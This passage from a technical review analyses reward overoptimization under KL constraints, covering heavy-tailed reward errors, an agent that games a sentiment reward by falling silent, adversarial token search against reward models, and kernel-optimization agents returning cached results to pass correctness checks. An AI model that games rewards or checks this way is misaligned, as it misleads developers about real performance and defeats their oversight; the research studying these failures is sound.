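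Two features of the design make the low end of the curve harder to interpret. The proxies made one pass through the data, with 600 comparisons per weight update, so a proxy trained on 600 comparisons had one update and one trained on 300,000 had 500. Gao and colleagues ruled out too few updates as the cause of poor results on small datasets, but Aouad and colleagues report no similar check. The number of prompts also grew with *M*, from 2 to 1,000. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, and adding comparisons on the same prompts could have a quite different effect.

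The experiments also do not test the budget rule directly, because the fits use the height of each peak and the rule is about the KL at which the peak occurs. If *p* is close to 1, the recommended budget for the largest dataset is over 12 nats, but best-of-8,192 has a KL of 8.0 nats and reweighting 8,192 responses cannot exceed 9.0 nats. A direct test would plot the KL at each peak against log *M*. A slope of 1 would support the rule, and a slope of one half would match the construction.

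### Why the curve grows with the data

The theory explains the observed growth less well than the fits suggest. In the experiments, each response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were really independent, the labels could show at most that a response beat one other. The winner of a random pair averages μ + 0.56σ, so no policy could gain more than 0.56σ, whether it had 600 comparisons or 300,000. The test prompts were also new, so none of their responses had appeared in the training pairs.

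The proxies must therefore have learned general features of good answers from the training pairs and applied them to new ones. The theory leaves this out, except to the extent that *p* represents it. The fitted law may well hold reliably, but it needs an explanation based on how reward models generalize.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a similar model and has the same difficulty. It proves a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a designer must supply for optimization to be safe. The bound is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is now the largest chance that an outcome is attainable. Because any one good outcome may be out of reach, the designer has to specify about 1/*p* alternatives. To allow for generalization, the paper groups outcomes into cells that share a reward and proves the same bound with *p* replaced by the chance that a cell is attainable.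 When similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, grouping them hardly raises *p*, so the paper argues that generalization would not reduce the requirement much. But the cells still have independent rewards, which seems a poor description of a reward model that learns, say, that people dislike factual errors in any answer.

Generalization also means that a dataset's value depends on which pairs it contains, as well as how many. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) sampled several responses to each prompt and compared the best with a random one or the worst. With 16 responses per prompt, 2,048 comparisons gave a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons with two responses per prompt, though generating the responses took twice as much computation. The larger dataset should support 1.4 more nats by the log *M* rule. *Which Pairs to Compare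 for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) found in synthetic tests that concentrating comparisons on the base policy's likely responses worked badly and barely improved with more data. Choosing pairs for the information they would provide led to much better policies in the same tests.

The assumption that gold scores are normally distributed is a smaller concern. Aouad and colleagues examined gold scores on four test prompts and found all four distributions skewed towards low scores. A shorter upper tail would make the gains at high KL smaller than the theory predicts, but the square-root-logarithmic form still fitted the peaks.

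### A plateau instead of a decline

The theoretical limit levels off once the KL budget passes log(1 + 2*pM*), but it never falls. The construction cannot produce a decline either, because its proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. Average proxy reward therefore equals average true reward, and a larger budget cannot lower it. The warning that too large a budget risks overoptimization is based on experiments, not on the theorem.

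Within the same model, a worse proxy can make the gain decline as the KL budget grows. Suppose that the base policy sometimes gives responses nobody compared, and that the proxy assigns them random scores, some of them very high. With a small budget, the optimized policy shifts mostly towards responses that won their comparisons. As the budget grows, it shifts towards the highest-scoring responses, which are increasingly uncompared ones with an average reward of μ. The gain then shrinks towards zero, though it would become negative only if the proxy tended to score bad responses higher.

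Mroueh derives a decline by also assuming that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows with KL. The upper bound on the true reward then becomes σ√(2*K*) minus a term proportional to a second KL, that of the policy tilted towards the true reward. If the two KLs were equal, this bound would have the same form as the 2022 formula for best-of-*n*. The result links the decline to overestimation, but does not explain why reward models overestimate or how much data would prevent it.

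In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, optimization can do much worse than the base policy because the base policy is better than most of what a capable optimizer could bring about. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. The model of Aouad and colleagues doesn't have this gap between the base policy and the alternatives, since unseen responses are on average exactly as good as the base policy's. Including the gap seems more realistic for a language model, since most strings of text are worse answers than a fine-tuned model's. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves that, under a mild condition, some positive amount of optimization on some proxy beats the base policy, however few bits the designer provides.

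### Budgets for reinforcement learning

Aouad and colleagues trained no policies with reinforcement learning, and they leave that and human preferences to further work. The budget rule may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because some of the KL there comes from changes that don't affect the proxy score. Wolf and colleagues trained their first proxy on answers to only 1,000 instructions, and log 1,000 is 6.9. The gold reward did not collapse until about 200 nats, so a developer who stopped a similar run at 7 nats would probably give up most of the improvement.

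## Heavy-tailed reward errors: large proxy gains at almost no KL

The limit σ√(2*K*) on the reward gain within a KL budget *K* assumes that extreme rewards are about as rare under the base policy as they are in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that the limit can fail without this assumption. If the errors in the proxy reward have heavy enough tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true reward. A developer who looked only at the KL would conclude that almost no optimization had taken place.

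### Heavy and light tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail, the probability of exceeding a value *t*, eventually falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as *t* grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and so is any reward with an upper limit.

If a reward exceeds *t* with probability *t*⁻³, a reward above 10 is also above 100 one time in a thousand. If the probability is *e*⁻ᵗ, this happens about one time in 10³⁹.

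*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies tails by an exponent θ, where the tail falls roughly like exp(−*t*^θ). Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1.

### A rare response with an enormous reward

Suppose the base policy's average reward is zero and a response's reward exceeds *t* with probability *F*(*t*). For a target gain *c* and a threshold *t* larger than *c*, raise the total probability of responses scoring above *t* to *c*/*t* and scale down the rest. The responses above the threshold then contribute more than *c* to the average. The others keep their relative probabilities, so their contribution is close to zero when *t* is large. The total gain is therefore at least *c* in the limit of large *t*.

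The KL follows from the formula for making a rare event more likely:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{F(t)}+\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-F(t)}.$$

The second term goes to zero as *t* grows. The first is at most (*c*/*t*) log(1/*F*(*t*)). Under a heavy tail, log(1/*F*(*t*)) grows more slowly than *t*, so this bound also goes to zero.

With a tail of *t*⁻³ and *c* = 10, the base policy exceeds a threshold of *t* = 1,000 once in a billion responses, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. The first term of the KL is 0.01 × log(10,000,000), or 0.16 nats, and the second subtracts 0.01, so the KL is 0.15 nats. At *t* = 1,000,000, it is 0.0003 nats. Responses above the threshold average 1.5*t* under this power law, so the reward actually rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations. The table gives the KL for other tails with the same *c*.

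| Probability of exceeding *t* | KL at *t* = 100 | KL at *t* = 1,000 | KL at *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*⁻³ | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−√*t*) | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| exp(−*t*) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 5 million |

The exponential distribution is the boundary case, where the KL converges to *c*. For a normal distribution, the construction uses much more KL than necessary to raise the average, but even the best policy, the exponentially tilted one, needs 50 nats to raise it by ten standard deviations. Chi-squared divergence does not stay small under the construction because it squares the probability ratio, which is ten million at *t* = 1,000.

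Exponential tilting does not define a policy when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, because the normalizing constant *Z*, the average of exp(*r*/β) under that policy, is infinite for every β. The KL-penalized objective then has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the true reward is light-tailed, a vanishing KL can change its average only by a vanishing amount. The proof assumes nothing about how the errors relate to the true reward. If the true reward is heavy-tailed as well, the KL gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the result, points out that the true reward could then even go to minus infinity.

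### From distributions to language models

The construction changes a distribution of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens one at a time. The result still applies because each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the base probability of every response whose reward is above the threshold by one constant, and the base probabilities of all other responses by another. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule, the KL between the two policies equals the KL between their reward distributions. A token-by-token model can reproduce the new distribution exactly by assigning each next token its probability under that distribution, conditional on the text so far.

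A model with a finite context window can give only finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat it as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and it reaches large enough values. The proof also doesn't cover agents that use tools with random results, because a policy can change the odds of its own actions but not of what the tools return.

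The proof shows only that such policies exist. Under a *t*⁻³ tail, training that samples from the base policy would need about a billion responses to see one reward above 1,000, and that response would be easy to spot in a log of the highest rewards. A policy can more plausibly reach extreme rewards through an error it can exploit gradually.

Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on the number of times "the" appeared in the response. A controller adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was artificial, and the researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the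 result.

They think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase proxy reward and KL without limit, possibly along with the true reward, than to settle on a policy with near-zero KL. Their main concern is a fixed KL budget. If a policy exploits the error in 1% of its responses, under the *t*⁻³ tail, moving from rewards above 1,000 to rewards above 10,000 raises the proxy gain from 15 to 150 and adds only 0.07 nats of KL. If the budget is already full, the policy must save those nats elsewhere. Exploiting the error less often would lose a lot of proxy reward, while giving up some true quality would lose little. They therefore expect the true reward to end up close to the base policy's.

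### Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves a positive result for a proxy reward *U* = *X* + *V*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* the error. If *X* and *V* are independent under the base policy and both light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

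The tilting formula gives a short proof. Let *p*_X and *p*_V be the distributions of the error and the true reward under the base policy. Under the tilted policy, their joint distribution is

$$p_\beta(x,v)\;\propto\;p_X(x)\,p_V(v)\,e^{(x+v)/\beta}=\big[p_X(x)\,e^{x/\beta}\big]\big[p_V(v)\,e^{v/\beta}\big].$$

This is a product of two separate tilts, so the true reward *V* has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same β. As β shrinks, the tilt moves *V* towards its highest values.

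At a given β, the error does not reduce the gain in true reward, but it adds to the KL, since the total is the sum of the KLs of the two tilts. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed and the error has a third of the variance of the true reward, a quarter of the KL goes to raising the error. The true reward then gains 87% of what it would gain from the same KL without error.

The theorem is not quite right as stated, because the tilted policy has to exist for every β and light tails don't guarantee that. Suppose the error *X* is exponential with mean 1, which counts as light-tailed, and the true reward is standard normal. The average of exp(*X*/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so the objective has no maximum there. For β above 1, the true reward gains 1/β, which is always less than one standard deviation. A budget of 7.1 nats raises the true reward by 0.9 and the error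 by 9, whereas without error it would raise the true reward by 3.8. A larger budget goes almost entirely to the error. The theorem therefore needs tails thinner than every exponential, such as those of normal or bounded variables.

### Selecting for high reward

The paper proves parallel results for a different model of optimization, which keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, again assuming that error and true reward are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error and an ordinary true reward.

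With an error tail of *t*⁻³ and a standard normal true reward, keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 100 gives a KL of 13.8 nats and raises the mean true reward by about 0.03 standard deviations. Unlike in the low-KL construction, the KL here is large. It correctly indicates strong selection, but it doesn't show that the selection barely raised the true reward.

For errors with tails thinner than every exponential, the true reward of the selected responses grows without limit. An exponential error is again an intermediate case, and in the normal example the gain in true reward levels off at one standard deviation.

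El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-*n* sampling with independent errors, using *n* up to 65,536. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error in all but one extreme case. When the error was normal, the true reward kept rising with *n*. With lognormal and Student *t* errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the decline began when *n* was about 100 to 1,000, a KL of about 4 to 6 nats. Heavy-tailed error can therefore produce a rise and fall like those in the scaling-law experiments, but independent error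 cannot push the true reward below the base policy's level in the limit.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They measured the tail of the whole proxy reward because nobody can observe the error separately. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

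"Catastrophic Goodhart" first tests two reward models on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The paper then tests Starling on 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, where its scores were approximately normal with a longer lower tail. The second test is more relevant because a base policy does not produce random tokens.

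Samples provide little evidence about very rare responses. If the tail were *t*⁻³, the highest of 30,000 scores would be around 31, but the 0.15-nat construction uses scores above 1,000. Any estimate of the tail beyond the sampled scores has to come from extrapolating the curve.

The researchers therefore also searched directly for high-scoring responses with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method from jailbreak research that repeatedly swaps tokens in a sequence to raise its score. After 1,000 iterations, the best 133-token sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about 10 nats per token, nearly as unlikely as tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary.

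Suppose a policy gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL is 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats, and its average reward rises by only 0.026. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would give the same KL. A sequence this unlikely would need a score of about 90,000 to raise the average reward by 10 at a KL of 0.15 nats. The search found no score close to that, though it covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

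*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every possible one-token response with ten open reward models, which avoids the limits of sampling. This is feasible only because the responses are short.

A reward error can also be dangerous without a heavy tail. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a judge that slightly overrates a few bad outputs which the base policy almost never produces. If these outputs have a total probability of one in 100,000, a test on 16,000 base-policy samples misses them all 85% of the time. Strong optimization still makes the policy concentrate on them. With a bounded reward, though, this is visible in the KL, which reaches 11.5 nats once the policy produces only these outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling outputs for human labelling from a distribution shifted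 towards those that optimization could favour.

### Heavier tails in 2026 experiments

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the transformed scores of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, with a KL penalty, and measured the gold reward with a stronger reward model. With powers of 6 and above, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as KL grew, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

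Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-*n* would pick the same response either way, but it does change how much weight the highest scores get in the policy's updates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, the gold reward was much more stable and usually levelled off.

They also studied an attack on an unmodified reward model, in which the policy searched for token sequences that scored abnormally high, even if they were nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This is the most direct evidence so far that optimization can uncover extreme rewards. But these rewards came from the attacking policies, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the base policy, and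 a tail heavier than a normal distribution's can still be light.

### Why light-tailed reward models still fail

These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization. It should not fall if reward models have light-tailed errors independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true reward, because responses with high error may also have features that people dislike. They also mention other possibilities, such as heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models but not in the open ones.

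The assumption that the error is independent is a simplification. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post, explains that the assumption came from an interest in regressional Goodhart, and describes it as more interesting that bad outcomes are possible even with independent error.

Weakening the assumption without losing the guarantee is difficult. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example with a standard normal true reward. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but selecting for high proxy reward does not make the true reward grow without limit. The true reward approaches 1 as the threshold rises, not zero as the paper says, because among the responses with noisy scores, those with the highest true reward need the smallest error to pass the threshold.

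A small change to the example makes optimization harmful. Suppose that only bad responses, with true rewards between −2 and −1, have noisy scores. Keeping responses with a proxy reward above 2 gives a KL of 3.5 nats and an average true reward of 1.6. With a threshold of 3, the KL is 5.7 nats and the average is 0.5. With a threshold of 4, the KL is 7.5 nats and the average is about −1, one standard deviation below the base policy. Most responses above 2 are good, but nearly all of those above 4 are bad responses with scores raised by noise. True reward rises and then falls, as in the scaling laws, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

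Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the case where error and true reward are jointly normal. If the true reward has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the average true reward changes by (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) for each point of proxy reward at high thresholds. This ratio is positive under their assumption that the true reward varies more than the error, but it can be negative otherwise. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, each point of proxy reward lowers the average true reward by a quarter of a point. Because the relationship is linear, it cannot explain why true reward would rise and then fall.

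They also give an example of dependent, heavy-tailed error in which optimization drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The heaviness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm optimization will do. It also depends on what the high-error responses are like, which is harder to measure.

### Extreme rewards in code and agent tasks

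Reward models trained on human preferences may be an unusually mild case. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavier tails where the reward measures real-world outcomes. Wealth follows a power law, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators can score thousands of times more than normal.

Software optimization already produces rewards like these. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes AI agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In some early runs, the code returned cached results after the first iteration and still passed the correctness checks, so the reported speedup exceeded 1,000x.

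Suppose an agent is rewarded in proportion to speedup, and its base policy uses such a trick, worth a factor of 1,000, in one run out of 1,000. Using the trick in one run out of 100 instead adds 9 to the average speedup, with a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats. Capable agents may find tricks like this often enough for training to sample them, unlike in the one-in-a-billion example.

Developers often deal with this by limiting the reward. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster kernels, smooths and clips sharp increases in reward and has a second model check large jumps for hacking. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) rewards a speedup *s* with 0.375(log₂ *s*)², up to a cap of 1.5, so all speedups of 4 times or more earn the same reward. The cap matters more than the logarithm because, if speedups follow a power law, their logarithm has an exponential tail but the square of the logarithm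 is heavy-tailed.

The low-KL construction is impossible if rewards are between 0 and 1, because *K* nats can then raise the average by at most √(*K*/2), or about 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. Clipping each response's reward imposes such a limit, but applying a bounded function to the average reward does not. A policy could still raise the average with rare, extreme responses, and optimization would favor keeping its KL near zero even more strongly.

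A bounded reward can also fail to match what the designers want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is its profit. If its rewards are clipped, it has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

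## A KL budget spent on silence: when the base policy is an imitator

Bounding the reward removes one way to gain a lot of proxy reward at a low KL. Another remains because the base policy, a language model trained to predict text that people wrote, only approximates the human behaviour that developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can stay close to the base policy in KL while behaving in ways those people never would.

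Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is 0.005 nats and KL(agent ‖ imitator) is 0.002 nats, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because people never take the action. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Making the imitator's and agent's probabilities smaller brings the two finite values arbitrarily close to zero, while the third stays infinite.

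An imitator has good reason to give some probability to actions that never appear in its data, since they may still be possible. If an action appears in none of 10,000 conversations, Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior over the action's frequency, gives it a 1 in 10,002 chance of appearing in the next one. An agent that always takes the action then has a KL of only 9.2 nats from the imitator. Training does little to remove this leftover probability because it minimizes KL(people‖imitator), which averages over what people do. The leftover probability is also mostly harmless while nobody optimizes against it. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction by themselves.

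### Cheap switches to simple behaviour

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and programs that predict the data well gain weight. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a predictor that rules nothing out in advance and favours simple explanations.

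Now suppose that the agent meets an event that has never happened before. The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a modified version. It behaves exactly like the original until the event, and afterwards it chooses actions that maximize the agent's reward.
2. The modified program is longer by at most *n* bits. These describe the event, the reward function, and a target reward at which the program stops searching for better actions, plus a constant.
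3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot favour either of them. The modified program still has at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original.
4. The same is true of every program in the mixture, so the modified programs together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight.
5. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

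The log ratio between the two policies, and therefore the KL, is then at most *n* log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.) If *n* is 30, switching to the reward-maximizing policy adds at most 21 nats of KL, whether the episode continues for a hundred steps or a million. The length matters only if the description of the reward function has to include it, and a number up to a million takes about 20 bits.

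By the chain rule, an agent that copies the imitator until the event uses none of its KL budget while waiting, so the whole budget is left for the switch.

As data accumulates, the simplest unprecedented event still to come gets more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses only the passage of time. "Step one trillion arrives" is an unprecedented event with a very short description, and there is always another round number ahead. So if a designer raises the KL budget as data accumulates, even as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, the budget will eventually be large enough to allow a switch. The simplest such event may be very far off, though, so the result matters most for agents that run for a long time and can wait.

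The KL bound is also less alarming when the reward comes from a neural network, which may take hundreds of millions of bits to describe. But the same construction works for any behaviour that a short program can produce, whether or not it maximizes the reward, so the danger is that some simple behaviour happens to score well.

Cohen and colleagues also ask whether total variation distance, the amount of probability one must move to turn one policy into the other, would do better than KL. With a cap of 0.05, an agent can move 5% of its probability to the behaviour with the highest reward, however unlikely that behaviour is under the base policy. They prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a cap, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. The cap therefore limits how often the agent does the worst thing, but not how bad that thing is.

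KL does better here because it accounts for how unlikely the behaviour was to begin with. Raising a behaviour to 5% of episodes takes 0.84 nats if the base policy produces it once in a billion episodes, and 11.3 nats if it does so once in 10¹⁰⁰. A finite budget also excludes anything to which the base policy assigns zero probability, but this excludes nothing when the base policy is a predictor that gives every behaviour some probability.

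### The silent teacher

To look for the same effect in a language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, counting both speakers.

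They first tried the standard method, a fixed KL penalty per token, but could not tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the policy. The trained network adjusts Mixtral's next-token probabilities, and one extra output sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token. The episode's total budget rose gradually over the first half of training to a final value of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

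The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student often replied with an empty line, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into an episode, and their total score is probably higher than that of a few cheerful replies. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for still more exchanges. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for this change or for making every reply empty, but it used almost all of that budget on empty replies, with moderate success.

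A large share of the KL came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines, so the agent needs little further KL to continue the pattern. Similarly, the change of spacing added KL essentially only once.

The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell of the table gives the less optimized policy's share of wins.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
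|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way. They reflect the number of transcripts compared, not the variation between training runs. The researchers trained only three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable for studying what a well-optimized agent does, but not every run found a high-reward strategy.

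Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent moved farther from real teachers than from Mixtral, which serves as a model of them. The agent is at most 10 nats from Mixtral, and 10 nats correspond to a probability ratio of about 22,000. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers.

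This argument is plausible, but the number is too generous because it applies to an agent that falls silent in every conversation. If the 10-nat agent fell silent in only half of them, the same conclusion would require silence to occur in fewer than about one in two billion real conversations. Web text also contains blank worksheets and unfilled script templates, where an empty line after "Teacher:" is normal. Mixtral may have learned the empty lines from real documents like these, in which case it accurately imitated sources that were not teachers.

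The experiment's link to the theorem is looser. In the theorem, high-reward behaviour requires little KL because a short program can search for it. In the experiment, as the paper acknowledges, silence is simple in itself and happens to earn a high reward. The paper also acknowledges that Mixtral and the training process are both too weak to show the theorized failure precisely. The teacher's policy was a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and the student's replies were nearly deterministic, which probably made them easier to exploit. The experiment still supports the claim that a small KL budget can move an imitator into a simple pattern that it then continues by itself.

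The paper suggests that this helps explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. It can only be part of the explanation, because the KL in their reinforcement-learning runs kept growing with the number of steps. If an agent had made just one switch that added little KL, its KL would have levelled off.

### Total KL against KL per token

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and continued training with the same total budget, which halved the KL per token. The 10-nat agents left about the same fraction of replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger fraction empty. If KL per token measured how unusual the behaviour looks, silence should have become less frequent.

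An episode with 10 nats over 256 tokens and one with 20 nats over 512 tokens both average about 0.04 nats per token, yet the agents with 20 nats were silent more often. The switch to silence happens near the start, so a longer episode just has more tokens after it. The researchers therefore advise anyone who fine-tunes language models to think in terms of total KL. A limit of 0.04 nats per token would allow 400 nats over a 10,000-token episode, many times what a switch like this requires.

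A cap on total KL also has a drawback. Suppose an agent improves its writing slightly throughout a 10,000-token episode, at 0.01 nats per token. That uses 100 nats, whereas the switch to silence used at most 20, so a cap between 20 and 100 nats would block the gradual improvement and allow the abrupt switch. The cap would also be hard to set, because the KL required for useful changes grows with episode length while the KL required for a switch stays the same.

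### Where fine-tuning changes a response

Other researchers have measured how KL is spread over the positions in a response, mostly to study how models learn to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. It used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model, and computed the KL between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position. For both models, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. In the terms Gao and colleagues introduced, safety training used most of its KL budget on those first few tokens.

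These values have limited meaning because they were measured on fixed answers that a safety-trained model would almost never write. They show how little training changed the model's predictions partway through a harmful answer, not how the model's actual KL from its base is distributed.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on how training works. Language models tend to continue a text in the direction it has taken, so once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest. Assuming this tendency, the paper proves that late positions contribute little to the gradient at the start of training, so updates mainly change the early tokens. Silence in the teacher experiment probably spread the same way, with the base model continuing what the first few replies had begun.

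The training method can change this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety and reports that the KL stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. Between its aligned and unaligned versions, the KL is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then gradually vanishes. Both versions differ sharply from the base model from the first token onward, because the base model starts answering at once. Where the KL appears therefore depends on which model is the reference.

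Training on mathematics problems also changes responses unevenly. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning had changed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions at each token of the trained model's own solutions. Predictions before and after training were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe, and at more than 98% under a more conservative one. On average, the difference was largest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again at the end, though individual solutions varied a lot. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, changed predictions throughout the response.

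These figures are for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's predictions with the average of the two. It shows where the predictions changed, but because it cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), it greatly understates a change like the switch to silence. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measured KL and also found consistently lower values after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

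Plotting KL by position would therefore show an early switch like the silent teacher's, but not whether the switch is harmful. The concentrated changes made the model more accurate in mathematics but useless in the teacher experiment.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL and changing the base policy. They would replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator holds many models of the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour it copies, and weights them by how well they fit the data. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less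 than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a pessimistic imitator has kept two models of how a support worker handles a chat. One gives a probability of 0.7 to replying and 0.3 to ending the chat, and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator takes the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it replies with probability 0.7, ends the chat with probability 0.1, and asks the worker the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and never ask.

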